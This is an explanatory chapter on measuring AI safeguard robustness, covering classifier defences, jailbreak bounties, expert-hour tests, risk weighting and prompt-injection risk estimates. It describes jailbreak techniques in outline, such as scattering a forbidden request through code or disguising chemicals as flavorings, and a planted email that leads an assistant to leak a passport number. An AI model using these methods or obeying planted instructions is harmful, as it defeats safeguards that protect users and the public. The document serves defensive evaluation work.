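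Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a defence of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers. The developers first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, which might allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid instructions for purifying restricted ones. A language model then writes example requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train the classifiers on these examples. The classifier that checks answers updates its score after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer midway.

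Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though participants extracted some harmful information and earned $95,000 in total. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The result therefore shows only that strong protection was possible with a refusal rate too high for any company to sell the product.

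An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, had much smaller drawbacks. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while raising refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing power by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The thousands of hours of human testing were therefore done on a different system from the one with the low refusal rate.

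Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants who got past at least one question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants or teams did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid them $55,000.

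Whether these results count as a failure or a success depends on the attacker. Under the worst-case standard, one universal jailbreak is enough to break the defence. But the participants had an automatic grader that told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Someone planning to make a weapon would have needed days of skilled work and, without the grader, could not easily have checked the answers.

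### A cheaper successor

Testers later found two weaknesses in the early classifiers. They could scatter a forbidden request through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or they could have the model write in a disguise, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made three changes:

- An "exchange" classifier reads each answer together with the request, so it can recognise a disguise that the request set up.
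- A cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The cheap one can afford false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything itself.
- In the final version, the cheap screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that looks for signs of harmful content in the main model's internal activity. The main model has already computed that activity, so the probe costs almost nothing.

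The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-weight model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights. The final system sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier that uses more computing power. In the results below, a high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

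| System | Computing cost, relative to the early classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing overhead is large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system, compared with 23.7% for the original. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for their own version of the early classifiers. The drop from that figure is about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less often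 than the final one.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is also thin, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the early classifiers, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in their questions, payments and main models. The 1,736 hours of testing do show that a universal jailbreak was hard to find. However, outside experts using automated tools and substantial effort found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although no participant in the bounty programme had. A public bounty can therefore underestimate what the most capable attackers can do.

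A successful jailbreak may also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two jailbreaks of the scattered and disguised kind. The model answered 74.2% correctly without a jailbreak, 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive worse instructions than the model could give, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find jailbreaks that reduce its ability less.

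OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier flags conversations about biology for closer checking. Cunningham and colleagues describe it but don't report its refusal rate or how much computing power it uses, so their paper gives no basis for comparing the two companies on either measure. A fair comparison would need the same traffic and the same attackers, since a classifier that covers one kind of weapon will refuse less than one that covers four.

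### Who bears the cost of refusals

The break-even rule helps to explain why Anthropic accepts these drawbacks when Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to. Here the ordinary error is wrongly refusing a request. The improved classifiers of 2025 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and stopped a further 81.6% of jailbreak attempts. If helping an attacker were only as bad as refusing an honest user, the classifiers would be worthwhile once attacks made up 0.46% of requests. If it were 1,000 times as bad, one attack in about 215,000 requests would be enough. Help with a chemical weapon could plausibly be far worse than that. The calculation leaves out the extra computing, and the 81.6% comes from automated tests, so the benefit would be smaller against a skilled attacker.

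At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. Some of those refusals would be correct, because the rate counts every flagged request. Anthropic's summary, however, describes it as the rate for harmless requests.

Refusals are also unevenly spread across subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. If one request in 500 concerned chemistry and all the refusals were of those requests, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing a quarter of chemistry questions. Refusals are probably much less concentrated than that, but a chemist deciding whether to use the product needs to know the refusal rate for chemistry.

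## Grading defences by attacker and by risk

A single worst-case score describes an attacker that a company choosing a defence may never face. The company can't judge its own risk from that score, just as a chemist can't work out her own chance of a refusal from a rate averaged over all users. It can learn more by scoring the defence against several kinds of attacker, measuring the resources an attack requires, or weighting each attack by its likelihood and harm. It can also relax the minimum in the formula for robust accuracy, so that one rare failure no longer determines the result.

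### A separate score for each attacker

Robust accuracy depends on $\mathcal{A}$, the set of attacks the tester allows, so a tester can compute it several times with different sets. Four kinds of attacker cover most real cases:

- An unaware user copies an attack from somewhere and knows nothing about the defence.
- A persistent user sends many queries and learns from the answers.
- An expert can do the same and also knows how the defence works.
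- A holder of the weights has all these advantages and can compute gradients.

If $\mathcal{A}_1$ to $\mathcal{A}_4$ are the attacks open to each of them, then

$$\mathcal{A}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{A}_2 \subseteq \mathcal{A}_3 \subseteq \mathcal{A}_4$$

and the true success rate can only rise or stay the same from one attacker to the next. To respect this order, a tester has to let each attacker use the weaker attackers' methods as well as his own.

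All the numbers in this example are invented. They compare two defences for the same chatbot:

| Attacker | What the tester provides | Success against defence A | Success against defence B | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware user | One copied prompt | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Persistent user | 200 queries | 30% | 20% | 9% |
| Expert who knows the defence | 200 queries, the design and a week's work | 85% | 45% | 0.9% |
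| Holder of the weights | All of the above, gradients and unlimited private queries | 100% | 95% | 0.1% |

Defence A is better against people who copy prompts, and defence B is much better against experts. Out of 10,000 attacks in these proportions, A would let about 537 through and B about 950. A tester who tried only the strongest attacker would rate the two defences as about equally bad.

The expert is hard to imitate, because a developer has to show the tester things it normally keeps secret. OpenAI gave the UK's AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy on biological misuse, and the private reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so the testers could probe parts of the system separately. Hardly any outsider would have this much help, though a former employee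 might come close, so a real attacker would probably take longer to find a similar jailbreak.

### The cost of breaking a defence

Success rates leave out how hard the attacker had to work. A tester can instead look for the cheapest attack that succeeds on at least a chosen share τ of inputs:

$$C_\tau(f) = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\{\mathrm{cost}(a) : a \text{ succeeds on at least a share } \tau\}$$

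The resources an attack requires can be measured in hours, money or queries, but queries alone are a poor measure when labour is expensive, as the 2021 phishing contest showed.

Tests of image classifiers usually count only the size of the alteration as a cost. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2023), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, add the computing time needed to produce it:

$$B = \|\delta\|_p + \theta\, T$$

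Here $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the alteration, $T$ is the time, and θ is how much weight the attacker gives to time. The usual test sets θ to zero. Suppose, in invented units, that one attack needs an alteration of 0.20 and a time of 0.30, while another needs 0.30 and 0.05. The attacker will prefer the slower attack when θ is below 0.4 and the faster one when θ is above 0.4.

To find the best attack for each budget, the team split eight known attacks into components, such as the loss function and the rule for taking steps, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on seven datasets covering images, phishing, network intrusion and malware, and recorded the lowest accuracy any attack reached at each budget. No single attack was best at every budget.

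The best attack also depended on the defence. In one test on handwritten digits, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on an adversarially trained model. This is strong evidence against testing a new defence with whichever attacks worked best on undefended models. Counting time mattered less under the usual limit on how much any pixel may change, since on the same digits the ranking of attacks barely changed for θ from 0 to 2.

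However, θ converts seconds into pixel changes, and the two have no natural conversion rate. The formula also leaves out the hours people spend designing an attack. The lowest curve describes an attacker who knows in advance which of the 576 attacks will work best. A real attacker choosing from the same list would do worse, though one with an attack that isn't on the list could do better.

### Expert hours

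UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures the effort an attack takes by how long the institute's own experts work on it. It compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a public jailbreak for one system, while breaking the other's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak.

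Luck plays a large part in a single search. If success is equally likely in every minute, the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, and one search of 7 hours is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 280 hours. The difference between the systems is more certain. If they were equally hard to break, the second search would take at least 42 times as long as the first in $1/(1+42) \approx 2.3\%$ of comparisons. This figure overstates the evidence for a difference if AISI chose this pair because the contrast was striking.

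The two times also aren't directly comparable, because the 10 minutes covered only using a jailbreak that somebody else had invented, while the 7 hours included inventing one. Once a new jailbreak is public, other people may need only minutes to use it, until the developer blocks it. A company that wants to know how many people could get past its safeguards therefore needs both figures.

Progress was uneven, and UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, and AISI saw much less improvement outside biological misuse. More capable models were not reliably safer either; in data from a public competition, a model's score on a standard capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences between systems mainly to how much effort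 each developer put into safeguards, so the hours experts need to jailbreak one product are a poor guide to the hours they would need for another.

In 2026 AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks. The similarity to the earlier figure of 7 hours doesn't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the system and the kind of request were different and the testers may have become faster. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

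AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert. Nobody can reliably estimate a novice's time from an expert's, because a novice may never find an idea that took an expert seven hours to develop. The reports measure whether a model complied, which doesn't show that its answers were accurate or that a novice could use them.

### Weighing likelihood and harm

A company with a limited budget also needs to know which attacks to prepare for. Apruzzese and colleagues propose working this out in three steps:

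1. Compare the attacker's benefit with his cost. A cheap attack with a high benefit is very likely, an expensive one with a low benefit is unlikely, and the other combinations are likely.
2. Combine the likelihood with the damage to get the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a defence. If the risk is high and the defence is cheap, build it. If the risk is low and the defence is expensive, don't.

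For everything else, the answer is "maybe", including the case where a company most needs advice, when the risk is high and the defence is expensive. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest estimating the human effort behind an attack from how long its code took to write, which the revision history may show. They admit that this is imperfect.

Numbers can settle some of the cases that the labels leave open. If attacker $i$ makes $n_i$ attempts, succeeds at a rate $s_i$ and does harm $h_i$ each time, the expected harm is

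$$H = \sum_i n_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

If an expert or a holder of the weights does 100 times as much harm per success as the other attackers, then over 10,000 attacks the invented defence A allows 9,100 units of harm and the invented defence B allows 5,900. B is then the better choice, even though it lets more attacks through. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared standard for how severe a jailbreak is, which could help companies choose values of $h_i$ consistently.

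Raff and colleagues use a similar calculation to sort attacks into four categories. An attack is realistic if it could happen and has a reasonable chance of success, and unrealistic if it is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent. It is solvable if the company can use a readily available remedy other than a robust model. It is impractical if the information it requires would cost the attacker too much. Their grid includes a "grey-box" attacker, who has partial knowledge of the system:

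| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with training data | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extracting data or copying the model | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evading the model's decisions | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

They recommend robust models as an important defence only in the realistic cases. For each cell of the grid, they roughly rate the quantities in their break-even formula as low, medium or high, and they acknowledge that these ratings are partly their own judgment. They rate data poisoning as unrealistic or impractical, but it was the most common worry in Kumar and colleagues' interviews. The two views are compatible if poisoning is rare but very damaging.

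The grid's white-box column is the least convincing. Raff and colleagues put the chance of white-box attacks near zero, yet they classify the attack on Cylance's malware detector as white-box evasion, and anyone could buy that product and take it apart. The grid may suit a typical company that runs its model privately, but a company that ships its model to customers or publishes the weights has to reassess the entries.

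A company can replace one of these guesses with data. Raff and colleagues recommend having people carefully check a random sample of the model's decisions, which gives a likely upper limit on the share of inputs that are attacks. If the checkers find no attacks among 3,000 inputs, the share is below about $3/3{,}000 = 0.1\%$ with 95% confidence. The method works only for attacks the checkers can recognise.

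### Estimating the risk from planted instructions

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* starts from one specific harm. An assistant can read and send emails, and its conversation with the user mentions something private, such as a passport number. The user asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the assistant sends the private information to the attacker.

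Google generates these emails with three automated attacks. Two of them use the probability that each attempt will succeed. One revises the email with a language model, and the other adds random text and keeps whatever raises the probability. The third also uses a language model but relies only on the assistant's written answers, which is closer to what an outsider could see.

Google then tests each finished email on many different conversations, because a real attacker wouldn't know what the user had discussed. This changes the mathematics as well as the scenario. In the usual formula for robust accuracy, the attacker chooses a new attack $a$ for each input $x$. Here he has to choose one attack before he knows the input, and

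$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{success}(a,x)] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a \mathrm{success}(a,x)\right]$$

In the earlier example with ten images and two attacks, an attacker who could choose an attack for each image fooled eight, but one who had to choose in advance would fool only five. Someone who plants an email is more like the second attacker, so the usual formula would overstate the danger.

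Despite the title, the method measures only the chance that an attack works once the assistant has read it. The risk also depends on how often attackers send such emails and how much damage each success does. The success rate is still worth measuring separately, because an assistant can remain highly vulnerable for years before anyone exploits it.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google tests complete products, such as Gmail and Docs. The company collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, and uses a language model to generate variants. It then simulates the attacks on the whole product with and without a given defence. The difference shows what the defence adds to the existing layers, which may be little if they stop the same attacks. However, testing with variants of known attacks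 can miss new methods, so Google also needs attackers who try to invent them.

AISI's advice to developers says more about what a good test should establish. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks them to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, and preferably which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. They should then:

- list the safeguards, including those that control who gets access and those that keep the others working over time
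- collect evidence from expert attacks, fixed tests and automated tests, with outsiders either running the tests or checking the results
- plan regular reassessment
- explain why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and preferably let outsiders review the explanation.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also gives a worked example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This approach connects a test result to a decision, which a success rate alone can't do. But the developer still writes the requirement, and a weak one is easy to meet.

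### Robustness to most alterations

Two groups of researchers have changed the formula itself instead of the attacker. Both start from random alterations δ of an input and ask how many of them cause an error. Rice and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case*, combine the losses like this:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),y)^q\right]\right)^{1/q}\right]$$

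When $q$ is 1, this is the average loss over random alterations. As $q$ grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst alteration matters. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and 1% of the alterations of an image cause an error. The image then scores 0.01 when $q=1$, about 0.63 when $q=10$ and about 0.95 when $q=100$.

Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set a tolerance ρ instead. The model passes on an image if no more than a share ρ of the alterations cause an error:

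$$\mathrm{PR}_\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\mathbf{1}\{P_\delta(f(x+\delta) \neq y) \leq \rho\}\right]$$

The share of random alterations that cause errors is much easier to estimate than the worst case, because nobody has to search for the single worst alteration. If 3,000 random alterations of an image cause no errors, the true share is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

The tolerance $\rho$ also limits the success of an attacker who can only guess. If he tries $Q$ random alterations, his chance of success is at most $Q\rho$, so 20 tries at a tolerance of 0.1% give him at most a 2% chance. But attackers rarely guess at random when they can learn from each answer. Random noise of 8 brightness levels seldom changes a classifier's answer, whereas gradient descent nearly always fools an ordinary model within the same limit. Probabilistic robustness is therefore a sensible measure for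 accidental faults, such as camera noise, but a poor one for attackers who can search.

### Different access for different users

By September 2026, two leading developers were giving different users different levels of access to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Fable is for general use, and its extra safeguards block certain tasks in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

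The news article *Behold Mythos!* explains how this worked in the previous version, Fable 5. Classifiers flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying the model or building advanced AI. Fable 5 could then refuse or pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tell the user it had done so. A false alarm does less harm when the request is passed on, because an honest user still gets an answer. An attacker who triggers the classifiers gets at best the weaker model's help, unless he jailbreaks that model too.

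GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards on the general version might flag legitimate work. OpenAI also treats accounts it considers higher-risk more strictly.

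These arrangements sort users by how far the company trusts them, while the tiers in a security test sort attackers by what they can do. A skilled attacker can therefore end up with a trusted account. The operators of GTG-1002 had claimed to work for a security firm, the kind of customer that might qualify for fewer restrictions. Trusted accounts can also be stolen, so keeping the group small matters as much as choosing its members carefully. If each account had a 0.5% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure), the chance of losing at least one would be about 10% with 20 accounts and 63% with 200.

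The right test also differs between the versions. For Fable, a tester should measure how hard the classifiers are to get past. For Mythos and Astra's restricted features, the tester should mainly examine how the company chooses users and whether it would notice misuse.

### Guesses, flattering tiers and rare disasters

Weighting defences by attacker requires guessing who will attack. In the invented comparison, defence B allows less harm than A if experts make up 0.9% of attacks, but more if their share is below about 0.1%. Few companies could estimate that share to within a factor of nine. The estimate can also go out of date quickly, because a published jailbreak or an automated tool lets an unaware user do what used to take an expert.

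A developer can also report only the tier in which its defence looks good. Defence A's 2% would look excellent in an announcement that mentioned only copied prompts. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tests. That is a large improvement, but the refusal rate doesn't show how long an expert would need to write a new jailbreak. Naming the attacker before the test, as AISI recommends, makes it harder to choose a flattering one afterwards. Outside testing also helps if the testers get the version that users will get.

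Averages are least useful when a very rare attack could do enormous harm. Suppose one attack in a million does a billion units of harm. Over 10,000 attacks, that adds 10 million units of expected harm, which makes the difference between 9,100 and 5,900 irrelevant. The result then depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million figure, which no record of past attacks can confirm. If the true chance is one in a billion, this added harm falls by a factor of 1,000.

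A worst-case result doesn't require guessing who will attack, because it sets an upper bound on the success rate of every weaker tier of attacker. If someone with the weights and unlimited effort truly succeeds 5% of the time, no attacker with fewer advantages can exceed 5% on the same task. A high worst-case rate is less informative about weaker attackers. Defence A, for example, fails every time against someone with the weights but only 2% of the time against an unaware user.

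Testers measure only the attacks they try, so the attack success rate they report can be lower than the true worst case, as it was when GPT-5 Mini faced only AgentDojo's fixed attack. For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that no alteration within a stated limit will change the answer for a particular picture. Such a proof does bound the worst case, but only for that kind of alteration.

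A failed search supports a much weaker claim. If experts spend 100 hours attacking a defence without breaking it, and success is equally likely in every hour, we can be 95% confident that the average time to break it is more than about 33 hours. This estimate applies only to attackers with the same skills, tools and access. Someone with a new method could still break the defence within a few hours.
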